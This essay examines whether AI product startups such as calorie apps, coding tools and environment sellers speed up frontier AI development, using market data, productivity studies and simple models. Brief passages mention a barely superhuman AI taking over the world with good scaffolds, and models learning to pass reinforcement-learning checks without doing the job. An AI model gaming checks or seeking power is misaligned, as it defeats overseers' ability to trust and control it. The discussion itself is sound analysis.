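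A scaffold raises deployed ability, which is what people can get done with a model and everything around it. Underlying ability is what the model contributes to any scaffold. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) gives a simple example in which a general developer brings a technology to a performance of 21 and a specialist raises it to 25 in one field. A specialist in another field still starts from 21. In the paper's model, some specialists resell the technology without improving it, which is close to what a calorie app with a short prompt does.

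Deployed ability can become underlying ability if the model's developer adopts the technique. The developer can run its own model inside a good scaffold, keep the attempts that pass the tests and train the next model on them, so that the new model succeeds with less help. Product companies speed this up when they publish what they have learned. For example, Vercel, a web-hosting company, reported that one of its agents went from completing 80% of its test tasks to all of them after the company cut the agent's tools from 15 to two.

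But many tricks are useless outside the product. A prompt that reminds the model to look for cooking oil won't help anyone train a better model. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) warns that scaffolding improvements made for a particular model may soon become irrelevant. Frontier developers' own teams also now build Claude Code and Codex, and they are likely to find the general improvements themselves.

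### Whether using today's models better brings danger closer

In the 2022 dispute over startups, one participant argued that getting more ability out of existing models shortens timelines even if nobody trains a stronger one. A barely superhuman AI system might be able to take over the world if it had good scaffolds and APIs designed for it, whereas one with poor tools might need to be vastly superhuman. The participant thought the difference could amount to months or years, which would make a clever scaffold company far more dangerous than one would expect from its spending.

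Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the main opposing argument in 2023. At the time, developers were spending billions of dollars on larger models and perhaps millions on agents, which are systems built by adding scaffolds to models. If agents turned out to matter, he argued, unused ability would build up, which researchers call an "overhang". A later burst of spending on agents would then release it all at once, when models were much stronger. Improving agents early would use up the easy gains and leave less room for a sudden jump.

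Christiano guessed that if better agents brought AI progress forward by one day, people would lose a day of preparation now but regain half a day later, when AI is more powerful. He was sympathetic to estimates of the time regained from zero to 0.9 days. He thought a later day was probably worth at least twice as much for technical safety work, because researchers could then study dangerous systems directly. At twice the value, the half day regained would make up for the day lost, which is roughly why he felt ambivalent. He didn't recommend speeding up agents on purpose.

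If Christiano was right, the acceleration is smaller and less harmful, but stronger AI still arrives half a day sooner.

He also thought agents built from scaffolds were unusually safe, because they work through steps that people can read. The forum user habryka disagreed, arguing that complicated scaffolds added little beyond good prompting, and that developers would soon train agents directly on whole tasks by reinforcement learning, which would make their reasoning harder to check. Another reader pointed to Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well and got worse when its creators removed parts of the scaffold.

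Both sides were partly right. Starace's results show that scaffolds still make a large difference. But reinforcement learning on long tasks, which Christiano had expected to make at most a marginal difference, became one of the main ways to improve models. A scaffold that shows developers which tasks are within reach can therefore encourage the kind of training that habryka feared.

Other critics doubt that people would use the later time well. They think a smoother approach to dangerous abilities is worth little if nobody has a workable plan for when those abilities appear, so they would rather limit capabilities now. Progress might also build momentum, so that speeding it up by a day now leads to further speedup later. Christiano mentions this possibility and rejects it, but the investment that followed ChatGPT gives it some support.

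The overhang argument has also weakened with time. Christiano expected that speeding up progress now would slow later progress most in neglected areas, because spending there can grow most easily later. Agents were neglected in 2023, but by 2026 they were among the frontier developers' most important products, so a new scaffold company today has much less overhang to reduce.

### Tools for researchers and tools for dieters

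AI research gains nothing when an app helps someone lose weight. Forethought describes applications such as automated negotiation as peripheral to AI progress, and a calorie app is at least as peripheral. But a coding tool can help AI research if AI researchers use it, because they spend much of their time writing code to prepare data, run experiments and analyse the results.

The evidence on how much coding tools help has changed quickly. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers did some tasks with AI and others without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026), but the programmers believed AI was making them about 20% faster.

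METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, and the newcomers were 4% faster, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part.

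Studies of public code find that programmers are more active when they use AI tools, but disagree about how much. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the US, but estimated that programmers' quarterly output rose by only 3.6%. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports far larger effects, partly because it includes newer tools. It followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and compared each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier.

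Programmers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They recorded 180% more changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but their total use in the first three months did not. The data exclude internal company software, so the study may overlook useful work. Other public counts can overstate activity. GitHub gained 13.7 million accounts in one quarter, more than twice its usual number, but *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that such totals include inactive accounts.

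Demirer and his co-authors attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, since someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide whether to release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. This measures how easily one input can replace another, where zero means not at all. If AI code and human review counted equally at some stage, this elasticity would limit the gain at that stage to 26%, even if code became unlimited and free.

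None of these studies measures AI research. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates what this could mean for research. In the simplest version of the calculation,

*U* = *M*^β,

where *M* is the growth in code, β is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, and *U* is the growth in a researcher's total output. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is about 2.8. AI tends to write longer code for the same job, and allowing for this could bring the figure down to around 2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

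AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because research also needs compute. Kwa uses a rough rule from researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research grows with researchers' output to the power of 0.55. Under that rule, researchers who produce 2.8 times as much would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic itself assessed in April that the acceleration was "well short of" a doubling.

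Kwa's estimate is hard to reconcile with the weak link that Demirer's team found. If coding could replace other research work only as poorly as AI code replaces human effort on GitHub, Kwa's equations would imply that AI had made coding at Anthropic about 270 times faster, and Kwa doubts it is even 23 times faster. The two elasticities describe different kinds of work, so they needn't match. But a simpler explanation is that much of the extra code adds little to research, which is one of the main reasons Kwa gives that the true figure might be lower.

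Workers' own estimates fall in a similar range. In the spring, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers. Their median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

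Almost none of this can be credited to independent coding companies. Anthropic's researchers, for example, have their own company's tool, Claude Code. An outside company can speed up frontier research only to the extent that its tool is better than the one researchers would otherwise use. Suppose a tool made every frontier researcher 1% more productive than the next-best tool did. Research would go about 0.55% faster by Greenblatt's rule, and a year's progress would arrive about two days early. That would be a meaningful effect for one company, but few companies could achieve it, and those whose products don't help researchers, such as calorie apps, couldn't.

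### Companies that sell training tasks

Some startups train no models but still work directly on the frontier by selling AI developers tasks and environments for reinforcement learning. A programming environment, for example, contains a code base, a job to do, the tools an engineer would have and a program that checks the result. The developer has its model attempt the job many times and adjusts the model's parameters to make successful approaches more likely. A good checker is hard to write because the model may learn to pass the check without doing the job.

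Former Epoch AI researchers founded Mechanize in 2025. The company sells such environments, and some people worried about AI risk have criticised its founders for doing so. According to press reports in September 2025, Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

These suppliers fall outside the definition of an AI product company. They may use existing models to write or test their tasks, but developers buy those tasks to build the next model and advance the state of the art. A better environment can improve a model even if its supplier has never trained one.

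A product company can also start supplying training material to AI developers. Harvey could turn legal assignments into training tasks, and a customer-service company could sell simulations of difficult callers. If the calorie app packaged its users' corrected meal records for a developer to train on, that part of its business would be the same kind as Mechanize's, even if the app stayed the same for its users.

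## What open-weight and commoditised models change

A product company can avoid paying frontier developers. The calorie app could rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, or run one on its own chips, and Anthropic would get nothing. In 2023 some people expected this to become normal, predicting that language models would become a commodity like wheat, with so many interchangeable versions that no vendor could charge much more than its costs. Vendors would earn no economic profit, meaning no return beyond what their investors could get elsewhere, and little of what product companies spent would reach anyone building stronger models.

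The part about profit has held up better than the conclusion. Sacra reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26bn over the first nine months of 2026. But research is one of a vendor's costs, so a vendor can spend most of its customers' money on research and still make no profit. That is the normal outcome in Acemoglu and Linn's model of the drug industry, because firms keep adding research until they have nothing more to gain from it. Customers stop funding frontier research only if prices fall to roughly the cost of serving the models, so the relevant figure is the amount vendors keep after that cost.

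### Cheaper tokens and closer rivals

The price of processing text fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026 (presumably per million tokens), according to figures from Morningstar, an investment research firm, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, and Anthropic reduced the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

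The price per token can fall faster than the price of a job. According to Anthropic's pricing page, as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards split the same text into about 30% more tokens than older models do. A customer who upgraded from an older model and paid 20% less per token would therefore pay about 4% more for the same text.

Open-weight models have also stayed close behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that they had lagged by four months on average since January, or by 8 points on an index that combines many tests, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap hasn't been closing. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4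 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

These estimates may understate how far behind open models are. On tests with private questions, the best open models have recently been about 8 to 10 months behind, compared with 4 to 6 months on public tests. Their developers may be training for the public tests, deliberately or not. The gap in ordinary work could be even wider than on the private tests.

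Product companies began to use open-weight models much more in 2026. On the OpenRouter marketplace, these models' share of usage had stayed at around 22% to 25% through most of 2025, with a brief rise to 35%, according to the investor Tunguz (2025). On a similar gateway run by Vercel, the web-hosting company, their share of tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a record 62% on 22 August. Each gateway's figures cover only its own customers, so they leave out large companies that buy directly from Anthropic.

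Open-weight models account for a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. In June, they received less than 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway, while Anthropic received 61% for 32% of the tokens (Vercel, 2026). Anthropic therefore earned about 14 times as much per token as the open models did, or slightly more. By August, Anthropic was receiving nearly two-thirds of spending, even though open models were processing over half of the tokens.

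Anthropic may have kept its share partly because open models displaced other cheap models first. Vercel found that the main change in July was in personal assistants, where Google's share of tokens fell by more than half in a month and that of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, more than tripled. A product company that moves from a cheap Google model to a cheap DeepSeek model takes little revenue away from frontier research.

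### How prices fell while margins rose

Morningstar's 97% fall happened while Anthropic's revenue after serving costs was rising from 12 cents per dollar to 85.

Both can happen because an ability gets cheap after it stops being new. Suppose a vendor releases a model at $10 per million tokens and, a year later, releases a better one at the same price, while the old model now sells for $1. The price of the old ability has fallen by 90%, but customers with difficult tasks have moved to the new model and still pay $10. If the vendor can also serve models more cheaply than before, its margin rises. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak.

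But the largest premium doesn't necessarily go to the best model. Tunguz reports from company spending data that, a month after launch, Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11% of customers' spending with Anthropic. Willison (2026) links to a Financial Times story headlined "Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive". Most of the money for frontier research seems to come from models a step below the top, which are still much better than what a hosting company can offer for 50 cents.

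Anthropic estimates that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so if usage would have been the same without the cuts, they reduced revenue growth by about a tenth.

The effect on the margin was larger. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Its adjusted margin, which ignores share-based pay and donations, fell from 19% to 15%. Adding back the $600 million would have made it about 18%. Anthropic attributes the decline mainly to expensive short-term compute, and it might have lost customers without the price cuts. Still, cheaper models had begun to reduce the money available for research. The September price cut to Opus applied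 for at most a month of that quarter.

Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, says that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its current pace. He may be right, but steady spending wouldn't protect research funding, because vendors would have to process ten times as many tokens for each dollar of revenue. At Anthropic's average serving cost in early 2026, processing those tokens would cost $1.50. That cost would have to fall by more than a third before any of the dollar was left for research.

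### Whether fast followers discourage research

A developer that expects others to copy its model within months has less to gain from building it, but also more to lose by not building a successor. Suppose a new model costs $2bn to develop and earns a premium of $1bn a month until an open model matches it. If open models are a year behind, the developer collects $12bn and has little reason to release a successor early, since one released after six months would mostly replace its own sales. If they are four months behind, it collects $4bn, still a good return, but needs a new model every four months to keep earning the premium. Its spending on new models would then rise from $2bn a year to $6bn. But if open models caught up in one month, the developer would collect only $1bn on each $2bn model and should stop building them.

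So a shorter lag speeds up research until the lag becomes too short for developers to recover the cost of a model. The two-month tipping point in this example is based on invented costs, and nobody knows the real one. Frontier developers release models every few months and are committing more money to compute, which suggests that they haven't reached it. However, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would push each other to do this even without open models.

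The lag also depends on what closed developers do. Some developers train on the outputs of a stronger model, a practice called distillation, and they often have to buy those outputs, so some of the money behind open models goes to a closed developer. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) lists revenue from distillation among the things that Anthropic's amended filing left unclear. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7bn to $2.3bn. Distillation is only one way of breaking the terms, so its share could be far smaller.

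### The DeepSeek shock

In January 2025 investors briefly acted as if cheap open models would reduce the demand for compute. DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. A month earlier, DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the underlying model, V3, took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes staff, earlier experiments and the cost of owning the chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

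R1 had hardly had time to take anyone's customers, so investors were reacting to what it implied about future training costs. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, even say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They consider the models of summer 2026, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, a more serious threat, because they can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

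Spending on compute went up after the news about DeepSeek. In early February 2025, Alphabet announced plans for about $75bn of capital spending that year and Amazon for about $100bn. By October, Alphabet had raised its figure to between $91bn and $93bn, and Amazon expected about $125bn. Nvidia's market value passed $5tn the same month. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had responded to the DeepSeek news by citing the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

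The paradox is a reasonable explanation. If a training method gets more out of each chip, a developer with a fixed budget can build a better model, and each chip becomes more worth buying. DeepSeek also published its methods, so frontier developers could use them on much larger clusters. But the cloud companies were already planning to spend more before R1 appeared, and we can't tell from the increase how much they would have spent without it. The increase does show that a cheap and capable open model needn't reduce investment in the frontier.

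### A dollar spent on a hosted open-weight model

Most product companies that use open-weight models rent them from a host such as Together AI or Fireworks, which runs the model and charges by the token. The host usually rents its chips from a cloud company, which bought them from Nvidia or another chip maker. The product company may also go through a router such as OpenRouter, which takes a fee of about 5%, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*.

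The table compares a dollar spent on an open-weight model with a dollar of Anthropic's revenue. Apart from the router's fee, the figures for the open-weight model are assumptions, because hosts don't publish a full breakdown. Anthropic's costs exceed a dollar because it made a loss.

| Cents per dollar of sales | Hosted open-weight model (illustration) | Claude, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
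| Router or partner fees, sales and marketing | 5 | 19 |
| Compute to serve users, including free access | 50 | up to 19 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | 0 | at least 36 |
| Licence fee to the model's developer | 0 | does not apply |
| Staff, other costs and any profit | 45 | 30 |

The licence fee is typically zero, since many open-weight licences let anyone host the model for free. But a court filing made public in 2025 showed that Meta received a share of revenue from some companies that hosted its Llama models. Developers can also host their own models and charge customers directly.

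Suppliers of computing capacity receive nearly the same amount from either dollar, about 50 cents from one and 55 cents from the other. If half of the host's compute bill covers chips and servers, Nvidia and other hardware makers eventually receive about 25 cents. The rest of the bill pays for electricity, buildings, interest and the cloud company's profit.

This money can still support frontier models. Designing a new chip costs about the same however many the maker sells, so income from hosts of open models helps pay for the next generation, which frontier developers then buy. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) puts serving at roughly two-thirds of all AI compute, up from a third in 2023, which gives chip makers a strong reason to care about it. In the short run, however, hosts and frontier developers bid for the same chips, so extra demand from hosts makes training more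 expensive when capacity is scarce.

The amounts are small so far. Together AI and Fireworks have each passed $1bn of annual recurring revenue. If they spend half of that combined $2bn on compute, that is about a fortieth of Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter. Other hosts and companies that run their own models add to the demand, but the largest cloud companies host both open and closed models and don't separate them in their accounts.

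A customer who switches usually spends less, too. Suppose the calorie app moves $1 million of annual spending from Claude to an open model at a fourteenth of the price. It now spends about $71,000. About $36,000 of that goes on compute, compared with $550,000 before. At the average rate in the table, Anthropic loses about $360,000 that would have gone on compute for training, research and internal use. The ratio of 14 comes from customers with different tasks, so a real app might save much less, particularly if it was already using a small closed model. Even so, a founder who wants to avoid funding frontier development can do so by choosing an open model that is good enough for photographs of food.

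### Who pays to train open models

Since hosts often pay no licence fee, developers need another reason to fund open-weight models. One is to sell a complement, something customers buy along with the model. Xu and colleagues point out that Alibaba gives away the weights of its Qwen models and charges companies to run them on Alibaba Cloud. Nvidia also releases open models, and anyone who uses them needs chips, which Nvidia sells. When Meta was releasing Llama, Mark Zuckerberg argued that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business model, and that Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed system.

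Other developers have less direct reasons for publishing their models. The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early work, and DeepSeek's founder has said that publishing models helps attract talented researchers. Governments also want alternatives to foreign vendors. Abu Dhabi's government funds the institute that trains the Falcon models, and China's government has promoted open-source software for years. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for encouraging American open models, partly because they might become a global standard.

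These motives can be enough because following takes less compute than leading. Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot, another Chinese developer, came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, about an eleventh of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ it estimates for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

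It is uncertain whether adoption by product companies encourages developers to release more open-weight models. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen by August 2026, and a model developer that sells hosting can hope to turn some of that interest into revenue. But a calorie app that runs Qwen on rented American chips sends Alibaba no money or data, and only adds to the downloads it can report. Llama was also extremely popular, yet Meta introduced its Muse Spark model in April 2026 without releasing the weights, so wide adoption evidently wasn't enough to persuade Meta to release them.

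Even when adoption leads to a better open model, that model usually reaches an ability months after a closed one did. Frontier developers can come under pressure from its release or learn a useful method from it, but the release rarely changes when the ability first appears.

### What a formal model of openness predicts

Xu and colleagues, whose model of the data flywheel appeared earlier, also ask how much a developer will choose to publish. Publishing more makes the developer's model easier to adapt, which increases use, but also makes it easier for the deployer (the product company) to switch to a rival.

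An invented example shows the three strategies they find. Suppose adapting any model from scratch costs the deployer $100,000, and full openness would save $70,000 of that when adapting the rival's model.

- If experience saves the deployer only $20,000 on the developer's next model, keeping the deployer would mean publishing very little or giving up too much revenue. The developer publishes everything, charges a high fee while it can, and lets the deployer go. Xu and colleagues call this "Harvest".
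- If experience saves $40,000, the developer can keep the deployer by publishing less, so that switching saves no more than staying does. It still charges a high fee. This is "Defend".
- A lower fee would make the deployer use the model more and learn more, so that experience saves, say, $60,000. The developer can then publish more and still keep its customer. This is "Dominate", and it pays when learning is strong enough for later fees to make up for the low early one.

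Openness therefore falls and then rises as experience becomes more valuable. A law requiring full openness can backfire in the last case. The deployer would leave anyway, so the developer has no reason to keep its early fee low. The higher fee can reduce adaptation by more than the extra openness increases it. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" when this early loss outweighs the later benefit of a rival's model that is easier to adapt. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience also works with the rival's model.

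Their result on subsidies bears more directly on product companies' demand, and implies that giving these companies more money to spend on models doesn't necessarily make the models more open. A small subsidy for using a model can help everyone if the developer would otherwise have chosen Defend, because the developer may switch to Harvest and publish everything. If the developer would have chosen Dominate, the same subsidy can lead it to publish less and raise its fee by more than the subsidy.

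Because Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying AI models fixed, their results can't predict whether more adoption leads to stronger AI models. They mention two related models, one about how a regulator's definition of open source affects what developers release, and another about companies that fine-tune open AI models without knowing how well the fine-tuning will work. Both concern what happens around an AI model more than how fast the frontier advances.

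### How Cursor became a model developer

Open weights can also turn a customer into a company that trains models. Cursor buys other companies' models, but it also trained small models of its own for Tab, a feature that predicts the programmer's next edit. In September 2025 it reported retraining Tab several times a day, using data on whether users accepted its suggestions. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

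In October 2025 Cursor released Composer, a model that could carry out whole programming jobs. Cursor trained it by reinforcement learning inside its own product, with the same search, editing and command-line tools the model would use for customers. Cursor had good reasons to want its own model. It was paying Anthropic and OpenAI for models while both sold competing coding tools, and a fast specialised model could do routine work for less.

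Cursor didn't initially say what Composer was built on. After it launched Composer 2 in March 2026, a user found a reference to Kimi in the model's identifier, and Cursor confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sacra reports that Composer 2.5 has the same base, and argues that open weights give coding companies more control over serving costs and how a model behaves. Starting from an open-weight model let Cursor skip the most expensive part of building a large model and spend its money on the part where its users and tools gave it an advantage.

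Lee Robinson, who works at Cursor, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, with the rest coming from Cursor's own training. If he was counting compute the same way as Epoch AI, Cursor's training took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ calculations, not far below Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for the original GPT-4.

Each request that Composer handles instead of Claude reduces Anthropic's income. But training on this scale requires researchers, chips and new methods of reinforcement learning, all of which can advance the frontier if the results are general enough. The maker of a calorie app just pays less after switching to an open model, but a company as large as Cursor may start doing its own research instead of funding other people's.

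## What would happen if the company were never founded

If the calorie app's company were never founded, most of the app's potential users would still want to count calories. Many would photograph their meals in another app, whose maker would pay a vendor for the model calls. The company therefore adds only what frontier developers would not have received without it.

### Who would have served the customers

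Suppose the app copies existing products and spends $1 million a year on Claude. Without it, 90% of its usage would go to rival apps that also run on Claude and spend 90 cents on the same meals for each dollar the new app spends. Anthropic would get $810,000 a year from the rivals, so the new app adds $190,000 to its annual income. If instead all the usage would have gone to a rival that spends 10% more on Claude because its instructions are longer, founding the app would reduce Anthropic's annual income by $100,000.

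Which models the rivals use can matter more than how many rivals there are. If they all used open-weight models, nearly all of the $1 million would be new income for Anthropic. Conversely, a founder who uses an open model in a market where everyone else pays for Claude takes money away from frontier research.

Customers might also have bought directly from the model developer. Fortune (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules as rivals to the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic receives the full price of a Claude Code subscription, whereas Cursor keeps part of what its users pay and can answer some of their requests with its own model. By 2026, Anthropic might have earned more from Cursor's users if Cursor had closed, even though Cursor had helped create the market.

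The effect of a product that arrives a year before its rivals is harder to assess, because it depends on how quickly a later rival would catch up. The figures in this invented example are the millions of dollars spent on frontier models by whichever company serves the market.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company is founded | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 14.2 |
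| A rival starts a year later and grows at the same pace | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9.2 |
| A rival starts a year later and catches up at once | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 14.0 |

If the rival has to win customers at the same pace, the company adds $5 million to spending on AI models over five years, or 35% of what it spends on them. If customers were ready to buy and only lacked a product, the company adds $200,000, or about 1%. Startups spend little on models in their first year, so a head start adds much less spending than its length suggests.

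A product that opens a new market adds the most spending on AI models, since no similar company is ready to serve its customers. But a general chatbot may already do some of what the product does. ChatGPT, for instance, can estimate the calories in a photographed lunch. Someone else may also have the same idea three years later. Suppose that without the company, customers would have got 40% of the usage from chatbots and later rivals over five years, at the same cost. The company then increases total spending on AI models by 60% of what it spends on them.

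New markets are rarer than founders tend to think. The calorie app wasn't a new idea in 2023. Lose It!, an established diet app, had added a feature in 2016 that recognised food in photographs.

Competitors also copy AI products quickly. Amazon previewed a rival to GitHub Copilot in June 2022, a year after Copilot's preview. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released a similar tool two months later, followed by Google two months after that. Google launched Deep Research, an assistant that searches the web and writes a report, in December 2024. OpenAI launched a product with the same name in February 2025, and engineers at Hugging Face built an open version within about a day. Their version scored 55% on the GAIA test of research tasks, compared with 67% for OpenAI's.

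These products were prominent, so they probably drew imitators sooner than an obscure app would. A copy also doesn't immediately replace the original. AI Central's *Access Revoked* reports that Cursor's annualised revenue grew from $1bn to roughly $4bn in the year before its sale, while all four rivals that Fortune named were on the market.

### The chain of displaced founders

The March 2023 post that introduced the calorie app also raised the possibility that a startup could lead more researchers to join a frontier developer, even one it had no dealings with. In the post's example, one founder builds the calorie counter, so the person who would otherwise have built it turns to AI fitness coaching. The person who would have built the fitness coach then turns to software that does middle managers' work, and that software's would-be founder gives up on startups and becomes a senior scientist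 at OpenAI.

The post also gives the counterargument that founders hear about each other's companies slowly and need time to change course, so the chain would take years to reach a frontier developer. The second founder would more likely build a calorie app anyway, lose to the first one after six months, and return to ordinary software engineering or even take up AI alignment research. The reply is that people who lose their first choice of work go into AI capabilities more often than into alignment, and that entrepreneurs are especially likely to do so as long as capabilities work pays more.

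Even if the reply is right about alignment, most displaced founders could end up in neither field. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *d* be the chance that a new company makes another founder drop an idea, *m* the chance that a displaced founder displaces someone else, and *f* the chance that a displaced founder joins a frontier developer. The expected number of people who join is

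*d* × *f* × (1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = *df* / (1 − *m*).

If *d* and *m* are both 30% and *f* is 5%, the result is about 0.02, or one person for every 47 companies founded. Raising *f* to 20% makes it one for every 12. All these figures are guesses, because nobody has tracked what would-be founders do after someone else takes their idea.

The available data on job moves are indirect. Tristan Botelho and Melody Chang sent out invented CVs for software engineering jobs in the United States, and the CVs of former founders received 43% fewer callbacks than those of applicants who had never founded a company. Returning to ordinary engineering is therefore harder than the counterargument implies, but this doesn't mean that frontier developers are more willing to hire former founders.

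Frontier developers hire many of their researchers from each other. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. In the same year, Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each. A developer that pays this much for particular people is unlikely to see someone who would otherwise have founded a calorie app as a substitute for them. Anyone who does get a job there usually takes it from another applicant, so the developer gains only the difference in ability between the two.

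### Researchers who leave and come back

The company's own hiring probably matters more than the chain. Suppose it employs ten people, each of whom would otherwise have had a 5% chance of working at a frontier developer. On average, it then keeps half a person away from frontier developers, while the chain in the example above adds 0.02 of a person. The comparison doesn't depend much on the 5%, because a higher chance would increase both numbers. But the developer can hire someone else, so this effect is also smaller than it looks.

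A lab's loss of a researcher to a startup can also be temporary. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, left Google in 2021 with Daniel De Freitas to found Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. In August 2024, Google hired both of them back with part of their research team, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7bn. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models. He had been away from Google for almost three years, but Character.AI trained its own models, so he had continued to do research during that time.

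Boris Cherny and Cat Wu, two of the people behind Claude Code, left Anthropic for Cursor's maker in July 2025 and returned about two weeks later.

Windsurf, which also made a coding tool, is a better example of a product company that supplied staff to a frontier developer. In July 2025, after OpenAI's plan to buy the company collapsed, Google paid about $2.4bn to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive, a co-founder and some of its researchers. They joined Google DeepMind to work on coding agents. If Windsurf had never been founded, Google might still have hired some of these people, but probably not as a team that had already built a successful coding product.

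A frontier developer that loses engineers to a startup can gain more work than it lost if it later buys the startup. Suppose two of the startup's ten engineers would otherwise have worked at the developer for all six years of this example. Over the first three years, the developer loses six years of work. If it then buys the startup and keeps all ten engineers for another three years, it gains 24 years of work from the eight who would never have joined. The net gain is 18 years, unless the developer would have spent the same money on other engineers.

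### Whether product companies drift into frontier research

In the 2022 dispute over startups, one participant thought investors and staff would quite likely push an AI application company into trying to build very powerful AI. The founder's original intentions would then be a poor guide to what the company ended up doing. The clearest case of this shift is Cursor, which began as a code editor that used other companies' models.

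Cursor was already training its Composer models by late 2025. In April 2026, it announced that it wanted to push its training "much further" but was "bottlenecked by compute". It said it would use the Colossus data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, which his rocket company SpaceX had absorbed in February. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that the agreement let SpaceX either buy Cursor for $60bn or pay $10bn for their joint work.

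Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a much larger model that the two companies were training from scratch, with ten times as much total compute. On the earlier estimates for Composer 2, that would be more than 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, over three times Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. The article also publishes new training methods. In one, Cursor inserts a short hint where the model made a mistake and trains the model to act as if it had seen the hint. This is frontier research by ordinary standards, so Cursor no longer fitted this report's definition of an AI product company by this stage.

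It is less clear that investors or staff pushed Cursor to build its own models. Investors evidently didn't mind, since they put $2.3bn into the company in November 2025, a month after the first Composer model came out, according to ABI Research. But Cursor also had a commercial reason. Tunguz points out that buying models from its own competitors squeezed its margins, so a founder with no interest in powerful AI could have made the same decision.

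Most product companies couldn't follow Cursor even if they wanted to. IDC (2026), a market research firm, calls access to chips the main constraint on developing frontier models, and a company that makes a calorie app has neither the money for a large cluster nor a reason to rent one. Some companies have instead given up their own models, as Harvey did with its legal model. Drift therefore seems to be a serious risk for large companies whose vendors compete with them, but unlikely for almost everyone else.

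### SpaceX's purchase and OpenAI's response

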